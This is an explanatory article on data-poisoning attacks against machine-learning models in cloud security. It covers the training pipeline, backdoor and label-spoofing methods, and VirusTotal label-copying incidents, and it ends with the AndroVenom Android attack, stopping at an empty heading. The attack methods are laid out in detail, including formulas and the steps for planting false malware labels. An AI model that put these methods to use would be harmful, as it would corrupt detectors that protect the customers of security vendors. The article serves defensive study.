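# Data poisoning of AI models used in cloud security: attack routes, detection and spread

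## How cloud security systems learn from data and how that data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Security companies have particular reason to worry because much of their training data comes from outsiders, such as files uploaded by the public, traffic from the open internet, and logs of accounts that an intruder may already control. Cloud delivery increases the potential harm because a vendor can train one model centrally and serve it to all its customers, so a flaw introduced during training reaches all of them.

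Data poisoning is older than most of these services. The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attack targeted a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, years before anyone poisoned an image classifier.

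### Four kinds of defensive model

A malware classifier predicts whether a file is malicious. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, for instance, sends information about a suspicious file from the customer's computer to larger models in Microsoft's cloud, and can upload the file itself. These classifiers train on large collections of programs, each labeled as malicious or harmless.

Network intrusion detectors examine traffic. Palo Alto Networks sells one as Advanced Threat Prevention, a firewall service that passes traffic to deep-learning models in the company's cloud. The training data are records of connections, again with labels. *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, reports that Palo Alto's researchers built a stand-in for one of their detectors, which looked for messages between malware and its operators,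 and trained it on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packet headers from web traffic.

Anomaly detectors for accounts and workloads (the programs and virtual machines that a customer runs in the cloud) mostly learn from unlabeled data. Amazon GuardDuty reads the activity logs of a customer's Amazon account, learns which requests are usual for which users, and raises an alert when activity departs from that pattern. The training data are the customer's own recent activity, most of which is assumed to be harmless.

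Language-model assistants such as Microsoft Security Copilot summarise alerts and answer analysts' questions. The underlying model has learned from a large body of general text, and the assistant gives it alerts, logs and threat reports when an analyst asks a question. An outsider can therefore try to influence either the training text or the documents it is given later.

Vendors describe these data sources in general terms and do not release their training sets. Researchers who study poisoning therefore usually train their own detectors on public data, and their results apply to a commercial service only to the extent that it resembles those detectors.

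### One file's way through the pipeline

Suppose an employee receives a Windows program as an email attachment. The security software on the machine has no record of it and sends a copy to the vendor. This stage is collection. The vendor also collects files in bulk from other customers, commercial feeds and sharing platforms to which anyone may upload. Outsiders have the easiest access at this stage because they can submit a file without breaking into anything. Cinà (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, explains the weakness in machine learning more generally. Hardware and labelled data are expensive, so developers turn to public data and ready-made models, which exposes their own models to poisoning.

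The file then needs a label. Far too many files arrive for analysts to examine each one, so software assigns most of the labels, often using the verdicts of existing antivirus engines. An outsider who knows what triggers those engines can alter a harmless file until they classify it as malicious, which changes its label without the outsider entering one directly. This is called label spoofing.

Feature extraction turns the file into a row of numbers describing its size, the system functions it calls, the kinds of text it contains, and perhaps thousands of other properties. Many classifiers receive only these numbers, not the program itself. This step may run on the customer's machine. In the cloud malware detection that MITRE describes, the user's computer extracts the features and sends them to the security company's servers. Anyone who studies the software on that computer can learn which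 properties of a file matter. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky showed in 2021 that this knowledge was enough to get most of the malware files they modified past one of the company's own models. They attacked a model that had already been trained, but the same knowledge helps a poisoner choose what to submit.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn features into a verdict, until the verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. Outsiders normally can't access this stage, but they can get in by stealing credentials or tampering with the training code. When several organisations train a model jointly, each has legitimate access because it sends in updates. NIST uses the term "model poisoning" for changing the parameters directly.

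Engineers then validate the new model by running it on files they held back from training, and release it if its score is good enough. An outsider cannot tamper with the test directly, but may have contaminated the test files if the engineers drew them from the same collection as the training files.

After deployment, the model gives customers verdicts on files, and anyone who can get the product can test files against it. Meanwhile, the vendor collects new files to train the next model. If the current model's verdicts help to label those files, its mistakes become training labels for its successor. Removing poisoned data from the collection does not repair a model that has already learned from it. MITRE warns that the behaviour may persist when the poisoned data is no longer accessible. The vendor has to find the bad samples and retrain without them.

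### Why the retraining cannot stop

Cloud security models have to be retrained because normal and malicious activity both change, which is known as concept drift, and a model that isn't updated becomes less accurate. Malware authors rewrite their programs because detectors recognise the old versions, and harmless software changes with each new compiler and installer. For an account monitor, most of the change is in what counts as normal. When a company opens an office abroad or moves a database, a monitor using last month's baseline flags this month's routine work. A vendor therefore can't rely on training once with hand-checked data, even though that would shut most outsiders out of the training process.

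Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running system because sensor readings shift as the plant operates. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being gathered. The detector learns to accept those signals, and later misses a real attack that produces them. Cloud vendors take a similar risk when their detectors learn from live activity. In all the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues discuss, the attackers crafted their samples after a system's release and relied on the system continuing to update.

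The vendor can choose how often to retrain and how strictly to screen new data. Waiting longer between retraining runs leaves customers without protection against recent malware. Strict screening also has a drawback, because a filter that removes unusual samples will remove some of the new malware that the vendor is retraining the model to detect.

### Poisoning, evasion and the NIST taxonomy

Most published attacks on security models use evasion rather than poisoning. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but leaves the model unchanged. For example, Palo Alto's researchers took malicious traffic that the traffic detector classified correctly with more than 99% confidence, then repeatedly adjusted it and queried the model until it classified the traffic as harmless with more than 80% confidence. Poisoning changes the model itself, so the damage spreads wherever the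 model is used.

Sources differ on what counts as data poisoning. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) presents NIST's definition as covering samples that an attacker injects into training data or into the data a model reads in use. Vassilev and colleagues themselves define poisoning attacks, in general terms, as attacks during the training stage. The narrower sense is more useful because a poisoned model is harder to fix than a planted document, which stops doing harm once someone deletes it.

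The taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, the attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail, which eventually leads people to switch a filter off. Security detectors are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they have so little room for error. The Palo Alto stand-in raised false alarms on about 0.01% of harmless traffic, or a thousand false alarms for every ten million harmless requests. A poisoner who raised the rate to 0.1% would leave analysts with ten thousand.

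A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one chosen input or a small group of inputs, such as the program the attacker plans to break in with. This is almost trivial if the attacker controls the labels, because they can insert several copies or near-copies of the program labeled "harmless" and the model will learn that label. A variant targets a subpopulation, such as all files that share certain features, and the number of poisoned samples it needs is proportional to the size of that group.

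A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In a malware classifier, the trigger would be some harmless property that the attacker can add to any malicious file. Of the attacks in the taxonomy, only backdoors require the attacker both to plant a pattern in the training data and to present it again once the model is in use.

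Clean-label poisoning can serve any of these goals. The attacker supplies samples but cannot falsify their labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this limit a realistic assumption and give the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but they are harder to catch by checking labels because every label is correct.

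Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the data and the model, black-box attackers have little or none, and gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. A common gray-box assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation, and the Kaspersky exercise suggests that this is plausible for security products.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

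Two parties with different aims work on the same model, and researchers express this as one optimisation problem inside another. The defender trains on whatever data the pipeline delivers and looks for the parameters with the smallest training loss, a number that measures how far the model's verdicts are from the labels. The attacker cannot set the parameters. The attacker chooses the poison, knowing that the defender will train on it, so as to maximise some measure of success on the model that results. In symbols:

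$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{P}} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*}(D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(\theta;\; D_c \cup D_p\big)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the training loss and $A$ the attacker's measure of success. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every $D_p$ the attacker is able to supply. One limit on this set is the quantity of poison, which researchers usually state as a poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, a training set of one million files contains 10,000 corrupted ones. There are also practical limits, for example that the files must still run or that the attacker cannot choose their labels.

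The kinds of attack differ in $A$. For an availability attack, $A$ is the model's average error on ordinary inputs. For a targeted attack it rises as the model comes closer to giving one chosen input $x_t$ the wanted answer $y^{*}$. A backdoor attacker wants two things at once. With $x \oplus \tau$ for an input $x$ to which the attacker has added the trigger $\tau$, $f_\theta$ for the model and $\ell$ for the error on a single input,

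$$A(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j \oplus \tau),\, y^{*}\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The first sum represents the attacker's goal of getting the answer $y^{*}$ on inputs with the trigger. The second represents the goal of staying hidden by keeping answers correct on all other inputs, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters to the attacker.

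Solving this optimisation problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the only sure way to judge a candidate set of poisoned samples is to train a model on it. Researchers have solved versions of the problem for neural networks and for simpler models such as linear regression, though Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may require white-box access. An attacker without that access can prepare the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Attackers can also skip the optimisation and submit samples with wrong labels, but these may have to make up a large share of the training data to degrade the model's overall performance.

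The formula also suggests why narrow attacks need fewer false samples. The training loss is summed over all samples, so a few false ones cannot outweigh thousands of similar clean ones, but they can determine what the model learns where clean data is sparse. A trigger is typically a combination of features that almost never occurs in legitimate files, so the clean data does little to constrain what the model learns to associate with it.

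### Why a good test score does not rule out a backdoor

Validation compares a model's answers with the correct labels on a set of test inputs. Take a clean model $f_c$ and a poisoned model $f_p$ that agree on every input without the trigger, which is what a successful backdoor attacker aims for. If none of the $n$ test inputs $x_i$ contains the trigger, then

$$\text{acc}(f_p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_p(x_i)=y_i\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_c(x_i)=y_i\big] = \text{acc}(f_c)$$

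where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two scores are equal term by term. With 20,000 test files and 200 mistakes, both models have a clean accuracy of 99%, and they make the same 200 mistakes. The attack success rate, meaning the share of the attacker's own inputs that get the answer the attacker wants, could be 0% or 100% without moving that figure. A larger test set does not help as long as it is clean.

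Real models never agree this perfectly. But any retraining changes a few answers, and a drop of a tenth of a percentage point looks like ordinary variation. MITRE similarly says that manipulated models may behave as expected under ordinary conditions and misbehave only for selected inputs.

If the engineers drew the test set at random from the same poisoned collection, it probably contains some files with the trigger. This makes matters worse, because those files carry the label that the attacker wanted the model to learn. When the poisoned model gives that label, the test counts it as correct.

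Targeted attacks also barely change average accuracy, since one wrong answer among 20,000 lowers it by 0.005 percentage points. But Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring the standard metrics usually reveals availability attacks, because those metrics measure the damage that the attacker wants. To find a backdoor, a defender has to search the training data or examine the model itself.

### Incidents and experiments on record

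Public databases contain very few cases in which someone poisoned a defensive model in real use. The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue has 68 case studies, which MITRE divides into 18 incidents and 50 exercises, or demonstrations by researchers. Most of them do not involve training data. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a page on a site that republishes MITRE's records, lists three that do. Only one of these concerns a security system. In that case, an unknown party uploaded mutated ransomware files to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in 2020. The other two are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be abusive in 2016, and an exercise on datasets from the web. Vassilev and colleagues add the attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. A second database, AVID (2023), also includes the VirusTotal case but took it from MITRE, so it is not independent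 confirmation. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) begins its list of prominent real-world cases with Tay, poisoned web datasets and the Pravda network, none of which involves a defensive model. The security company Trend Micro also applies the term "real-world" to a case about exposed AI models in cloud storage that MITRE files as an exercise by Trend Micro's own researchers. That leaves two cases involving defensive systems, and neither entry gives a detector's accuracy before and after the attack. Nearly all measurements of poisoned security models come from experiments.

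The reason the list is so short is debatable. Vassilev and colleagues argue that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. This is persuasive for a model trained on private, curated data, but less so for one that learns from public uploads, where an attacker only needs to submit a file. Victims may also fail to notice attacks, since a backdoor or targeted attack leaves the usual performance scores unchanged. A vendor that did discover one would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The databases include only attacks that were detected and reported, so they probably overrepresent clumsy ones.

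## False malware labels that spread between antivirus vendors

VirusTotal, where an unknown party uploaded the mutated ransomware files in 2020, is a free Google-owned service that runs many companies' antivirus software on the same file. Anyone can upload a file, by hand or with a script. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services inspect submissions. The report shows whether each engine (the part of an antivirus product that judges files) flagged the file and what name it gave the threat. The companies behind the engines receive the results too, and use them to improve their products. Paying customers can also get the files.

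This exchange helps vendors find new malware quickly, but it also spreads their mistakes. Suppose one engine flags a harmless file. VirusTotal may send the file to the vendors whose engines did not flag it, in case they missed something. Since analysts cannot check every file, some vendors will add a detection without checking it. The next vendor then sees several engines in agreement, although only one company judged the file.

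Product tests gave vendors another reason to copy each other's labels. Magnus Kalkuhl, a senior analyst at Kaspersky, pointed out in 2010 that testers sometimes compared products on hundreds of thousands of files. The testers could check only some of these by hand and classified the rest partly by running other companies' scanners. A vendor that correctly ignored a harmless file could therefore score worse because its rivals had flagged it.

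### Harmless files as tests

Kalkuhl also described an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version and publicised it in early 2010. The company made 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded them to VirusTotal. After ten days, the live commercial engines of up to 14 other vendors also detected the files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

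The antivirus company ESET, which was not one of the 14, thought the figure misleading. Several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one vendor's online scanner had called the files "suspicious" rather than malicious, which ESET considered defensible as a short-term warning. A VirusTotal report also shows detections at a single moment, and a vendor might have withdrawn its detection after an analyst looked at the file. These objections make 14 a poor estimate of how many vendors copied routinely, but they don't explain why so many engines flagged programs that did nothing.

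The error may also have spread beyond the uploaded files. According to ESET, at least two products flagged a new program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's samples. ESET wondered whether vendors had written a rule against that compiler because of Kaspersky's false detections.

The clearest evidence of copying came about by accident. In March 2010 Panda Security published a small, harmless program that let customers check their connection to its cloud scanner. Panda had deliberately set its own servers to flag the program. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine also flagged it, under the name of an unrelated malware family, Bredolab. By the middle of May another 22 engines had flagged the program, and 14 of them also used the name Bredolab. Some of those engines shared an owner, but 14 independent analyses of a harmless file would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong name.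 The error apparently spread from Kaspersky, which had complained about copying only months before. Kaspersky had removed its detection by early June.

Another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, ran a test without planting any false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files almost at once, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web's own never had. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier, so his numbers are less certain than Panda's dated list.

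### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported an accusation that Kaspersky had gone from testing its rivals to sabotaging them. The story, which iTnews also ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, relied on two anonymous former employees. They said that for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, the company had tricked Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging harmless files. They also said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, in part to punish smaller rivals for copying.

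In the alleged method, which differs from the 2010 test, an attacker takes a legitimate file that many computers contain, inserts malicious code and uploads the result anonymously. Engines should flag the doctored copy, but if a vendor's detection rule relies on parts that the copy shares with the original, the engine also flags the original and may delete or disable it on customers' machines.

Attacks of this kind have happened. Dennis Batchelder, who directed anti-malware research at Microsoft, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. After about six hours, he found that the code closely resembled a doctored version that Microsoft had earlier ruled malicious. Over the following months, his team found thousands of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. AVG's former chief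 technology officer described about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013.

Several companies confirm the attacks, but the case against Kaspersky depends largely on two anonymous accounts. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the allegations false and mocked the reliance on unnamed informants. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had been among the victims in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. That attack caused its products to flag files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. A Symantec manager quoted by SecurityWeek said that Symantec had investigated and had some suspects, but that Kaspersky was not one of them. Reuters said it had no evidence linking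 Kaspersky to the printer incident.

MITRE's cases of poisoned training data do not include this campaign, which suggests that the short public record of attacks on defensive systems is incomplete. The omission may also reflect the difficulty of classifying the campaign, because the companies did not say whether their faulty rules came from machine learning or from analysts and simple automation.

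Vendors responded by doing more of their own checking. The waves of bad samples reaching AVG stopped after it installed special filters and improved its engine, although the attackers may also have given up. In 2015 VirusTotal began asking large software makers for data about their products, so that it could tag known files and vendors could ignore false alarms about them. This protects popular software better than obscure programs. Sharov similarly said that Dr.Web kept a collection of clean files for testing but could never gather every clean file.

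VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) also told vendors not to copy one another's signatures without checking them independently, and required scanning companies to add their engine to the public site to receive other engines' results. Palo Alto Networks replied that the change did not affect its customers because it took files from VirusTotal but reached its own verdicts.

Opinions differed on whether copying had declined. John Hawes of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin said in 2015 that false alarms had spread much less between products over the previous year or two. Kaspersky (2016), in *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3*, complained that the situation had got worse and that some companies depended on VirusTotal's paid service. Hawes had seen the change in his own product tests, while Kaspersky was criticising competitors, but neither gave figures.

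### Which engines follow which

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked verdicts on the live VirusTotal service for 14,423 Windows programs. Users had uploaded all of them for the first time on 31 August 2018, and about half received at least one malicious verdict that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every program daily for over a year. They recorded each program's verdicts from each of 65 engines as a sequence of 0s (harmless) and 1s (malicious).

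If one engine copies another, its verdicts should change soon after the other's. Zhu and colleagues counted a case of "active influence" of engine $i$ on engine $j$ whenever $j$ changed its verdict on a file within seven days after $i$ had made the same change. The influence score is

$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{|A_{i \to j}|}{|A_i|}$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of times $i$ changed a verdict and $|A_{i \to j}|$ is the number of those changes that $j$ followed. If $i$ makes 1,000 changes and $j$ follows 300 of them within a week, the score is 0.3. The researchers calculated it separately for changes from harmless to malicious and for changes in the other direction. They also measured "passive influence", in which $j$ adopts a verdict that $i$ has already held for a week. This would pick up a vendor that copies settled opinions rather than fresh ones.

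Four engines, AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure, followed many of the others, but no engine strongly influenced all the rest. Passive influence was weak overall, though stronger when labels changed to malicious than when they changed to harmless. Engines with good reputations, except F-Secure, tended to lead the changes to malicious. This is consistent with some vendors adding detections because trusted rivals have them.

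The same data showed that some engines hardly differ. Zhu and colleagues grouped engines by how closely the timing of their verdicts matched, and at the strictest setting 16 engines fell into five groups. The largest group contained six products under different brands, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft. On average, a pair of engines from this group had almost identical verdict sequences for 98% of the files. Licensing may explain this, since vendors sell their engines to one another.

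However, timing can't prove that one engine copied another. Zhu and colleagues noted that two engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. The score also doesn't account for chance. An engine that constantly changes its verdicts will often change one shortly after another engine does, and F-Secure, which seemed to follow nearly every other engine, changed its verdicts many times. The roles also shifted in a 46-day check on 2,071 Android apps, where all four of the main followers became influential engines.

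Engines can also make the same mistake independently. The researchers used obfuscation tools, which scramble code to make it hard to read, to create 80 versions of two harmless programs. Legitimate software makers use these tools to protect their products. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. These engines apparently treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

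Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, questioned how much of the agreement between engines comes from direct links at all. They used about 25 million VirusTotal reports with scan dates from 2006 to 2016. For every pair among 93 engines, they calculated the share of files on which the two gave the same verdict. They then approximated this table of agreements $D$ as a sum of simple components:

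$$D_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} r_{k,i}\, r_{k,j}$$

Each engine has a strength $r$ of zero or more in each component $k$. The agreement that a component explains between two engines is the product of their strengths, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 explain an agreement of 0.72. An algorithm added the components one at a time, starting with the one that explained the most, and stopped when a new component explained less than 0.1% of the table.

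Sixteen components explained 60.6% of the agreement. Joyce and colleagues attributed this share to "first-order" interactions, which include copying, licensing and common ownership. They concluded that the remaining 40% or so must have more complex causes, contrary to the common belief that vendors mostly follow leaders. When they allowed the relationships to change from month to month, the explained share rose to an average of 73.7%, so part of the gap came from treating a decade as a single period. The explained share also grew slowly over the years, which the researchers thought might reflect more sharing of threat information.

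Neither percentage measures copying, because engines with no connection can produce the same pattern. Suppose engine $i$ detects a share $p_i$ of the files and engine $j$ a share $p_j$, entirely independently. They agree when both detect a file or both miss it, which happens with probability

$$p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Two independent engines that each detect 90% of the files agree on 82% of them, because both detect 81% and both miss 1%. These two parts are components of the kind that Joyce and colleagues used, so the explained 60% could contain a lot of ordinary agreement about real malware.

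Zhu and colleagues found that certain engines change their verdicts after others do, which is compatible with Joyce and colleagues' finding that such links do not account for all agreement between engines. Panda's file is better evidence than either study that a false label can spread by copying, because the copied name was wrong. But the file dates from 2010, and the newest verdicts in the two studies are from early 2020, so the extent of copying today is uncertain.

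### Uploaded text that engines came to treat as malware

An attacker can also manipulate what the engines look for instead of their verdicts. In 2024, G and Faloutsos reported such a test on 71 live VirusTotal engines in *MalFusion*. They used malware with publicly available source code, written for small internet-connected devices such as routers. They suspected that engines relied on readable text in the programs, such as error messages, to recognise malware.

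The researchers first altered the text in seven malicious programs without changing what the programs did, then compiled many versions and uploaded them. For one common type of processor, the average number of antivirus engines that flagged a file fell from 25.4 to 2.5. Two weeks later, an average of 20.5 engines flagged each altered file. The vendors had evidently processed the uploads and updated their products. This part of the experiment showed evasion followed by normal learning, and the engines' new verdicts were correct.

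G and Faloutsos then put the altered text into a harmless program that no engine had flagged. Afterwards about seven engines flagged it on average, just short of the eight they required to count a file as malware. When they submitted the same files again a year later, the average had risen to between 22 and 23 engines. In a parallel test with the malware's unaltered text, the average rose from about 23 engines to almost 36 over the year. Nobody had corrected the false alarms in that time, although G and Faloutsos say they reported their experiments to VirusTotal and the vendors.

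Almost no engine flagged the altered text when it first appeared, so its strangeness alone doesn't explain the false alarms. The engines apparently linked it to malware because the researchers had uploaded it inside malware. The researchers needed no false labels, since every malicious program they uploaded really was malicious. If an engine learned the link by training a model, the attack would be clean-label poisoning that causes false alarms.

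G and Faloutsos used only one harmless program, a sorting program of 41 lines. They compiled it in ten ways and combined it with text from seven malicious programs to get 70 files. In such a small program, the inserted text makes up much of what an engine can examine. A word processor or printer driver contains far more ordinary material and might not have triggered the same verdict. The test supports the claim that outsiders can cause engines to learn a false sign of malware, but it does not show how often this would affect real software.

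The increase over the year may have occurred because more engines learned the altered text from the uploaded malware, or because they copied the engines that had already flagged the harmless files. The study's design does not distinguish between these explanations.

False alarms on VirusTotal also do not always reach customers. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' VirusTotal engines with their desktop products. For every vendor, the two gave different verdicts on some files. Twenty-six of the desktop products had higher precision than their VirusTotal counterparts, meaning that a larger share of the files they flagged were malicious. Panda noted that consumer products may check a file against lists of trusted software before blocking it.

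### Copied verdicts, signatures and trained models

The harm from a false verdict depends on how a vendor uses it. If a vendor copies the verdict for one exact file, the error affects only that file and ends when the vendor deletes the entry. Every other vendor that copied the verdict must also delete its own entry, so the detections in other companies' products did not automatically disappear when Kaspersky withdrew its detection of Panda's program.

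A vendor may instead write a signature, a pattern that identifies a group of related files. A false signature affects every file that contains the pattern, including files that nobody has uploaded. Microsoft's quarantine of printer code shows how this kind of matching can block software that customers need. But engineers can remove a false signature once they find it.

A false verdict becomes data poisoning when someone uses it as a label to train a model. The vendor can then correct the model only by retraining it. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether this has happened. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) describes antivirus engines as black boxes that return little beyond a malware name. None of the tests and incidents above therefore establishes that a false label changed a vendor's machine-learning model, though the rapid updates in the MalFusion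 experiment are consistent with such a change.

Researchers describe how they label their files, which makes it easier to see how false labels enter other people's training data. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 that treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. Under that rule, one vendor's mistake can mislabel a harmless file. Requiring more engines to flag a file helps a great deal if the engines err independently. Suppose 70 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and a file counts as malware when at least eight engines flag it. The chance that a given harmless file is labeled malware is less than one in a million if the mistakes are independent, but at least one in a hundred if seven of the engines always copy an eighth.

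Zhu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give less weight to engines that usually give the same labels. Joyce and colleagues add that the weights should change over time, because groups of engines form and dissolve. They also found two periods, in the spring of 2011 and from July 2014 into 2015, when relationships between engines shifted abruptly across the industry, and they recommend rechecking training labels from those months. These precautions don't help when many engines independently misjudge a file, as they did with the obfuscated programs. AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware collections, exploits this weakness.

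## Harmless apps labelled as malware in shared training collections

### The ransomware uploads of 2020

In 2020 researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to MITRE, they found that someone had uploaded many samples of that family to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they shared one compile time, the timestamp from when a developer turns source code into a program. The researchers concluded that someone had used a publicly available tool to rewrite the code of a single ransomware file into many variants.

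The rewriting broke many of the copies. MITRE writes in its summary that they "would not always be executable", but in its list of attack steps that most would not run. Several vendors still classified the files as that ransomware family. It is debatable whether this label was wrong. The files came from ransomware and no customer would want them, but the broken ones could not encrypt anything.

Investigators could observe all of this in the files and the vendors' verdicts. MITRE also states that the altered files poisoned the data that models use to identify the ransomware family, but this is an inference, because the entry names no such model. The contributor keithmanville (2020) made the same claim in almost the same words in *added VirusTotal case-study*, crediting Christiaan Beek of McAfee, and the current version adds no evidence for it. The uploader's purpose is also unknown, since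 someone who only wanted to see whether rewritten ransomware got past the engines would have left the same traces.

### A known malicious file inside a harmless app

AndroVenom applies label spoofing to harmless programs, so the resulting malware labels are more clearly false. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues designed it for Android apps in *Trust Under Siege* (2026). An Android app is an archive that contains program code, a manifest listing the permissions the app requests, and resources such as images and screen layouts. The attacker adds a small file that antivirus engines already detect as malicious to a harmless app, then repacks the archive. Nothing in the app runs the added file, so the app works as before. When the attacker uploads the app to VirusTotal, many engines detect the added file and flag the whole app.

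The engines have a point, since the archive does contain a piece of known malware. The false label comes from the people who build training collections, who usually count the engines' votes:

$$y(x) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x) \ge t\Big]$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is 1 if engine $i$ flags app $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is the number of votes the builder requires. The label $y(x)$ is 1 for malware. There is no agreed value for $t$. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, describes earlier work in which researchers built eight versions of a dataset, with thresholds from one to eight engines, and trained a classifier on each to see which performed best. If the test labels come from the same votes, this procedure can favour the labels that are easiest to learn over the correct ones.

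Lan and colleagues chose ten malicious files to insert. More than 20 engines flagged each file when it was scanned alone, and their verdicts pointed to one malware family, so that the app would inherit a consistent family name. The files were of types that ordinary apps contain, which makes them less conspicuous to an analyst. They were only 22 bytes to about 4.5 kilobytes in size.

The researchers believe they are the first to identify this kind of attack. The doctored files that Microsoft and Avast found around 2013 relied on a similar trick, but the harm came from detection rules that also matched the original file. In AndroVenom, the harm comes from a model that somebody trains later.

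### The test on VirusTotal

Lan and colleagues tested the labeling step on the live service. They uploaded 160 altered apps, and engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of the 62 engines flagged each app, fewer than the 20 mentioned in the paper's introduction. Two further case-study apps received 22 flags each. Even 13 flags is well above the thresholds of one to eight described in *MH-1M*. A standard tool for extracting malware family names from engine verdicts also assigned each app to the family of the inserted file.

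Repacking an app changes it slightly, and that alone might have caused the detections. To check, the researchers repacked 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything and submitted them all. No engine flagged any of them, which leaves the inserted file as the only plausible cause.

A second test ran antivirus products for phones on emulators cut off from the internet, so that no samples would reach the vendors. Nine of the 14 products worked offline, and at least one of them flagged each of about 19,000 altered apps. Lan and colleagues give the average detection rate as 2%, but one product in nine would be 11%, so they probably mean that two products flagged each app on average. Phone products often rely on lookups in the vendor's cloud, which may explain why fewer of them flagged the apps.

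VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request. This would not remove copies that a dataset builder had already downloaded, or labels that others had copied from that builder.

### How the inserted file disappears before training

Lan and colleagues used three well-known methods of extracting features from Android apps. Drebin records whether an app requests particular permissions, calls particular system functions or contains particular network addresses. MaMaDroid calculates how likely one kind of system call is to follow another in the app's code. MalScan maps which functions call each other and measures how central each one is in that map. All three methods extract features from the code or the manifest, not from the resources folder, where the attacker puts the file.

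Write $s$ for the inserted file, $x \oplus s$ for the app that contains it, and $\phi$ for the feature extractor. Then

$$\phi(x \oplus s) = \phi(x), \qquad y(x) = 0, \qquad y(x \oplus s) = 1$$

Inserting the file changes the app's label from harmless to malware but leaves its features the same. The training algorithm cannot link the new label to the inserted file, because no feature represents the file. It can reduce its error only by treating the app's ordinary permissions and calls as signs of malware. If a mislabelled game requests access to the internet and the phone's storage, the model becomes slightly more likely to flag other games that request both.

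Harmless apps labelled as malware affect the model in the same way as label flipping, the oldest and simplest form of poisoning. Studies of label flipping usually assume that the attacker can edit labels directly, but AndroVenom shows how an outsider could get the same result by uploading files.

### General damage to the classifiers

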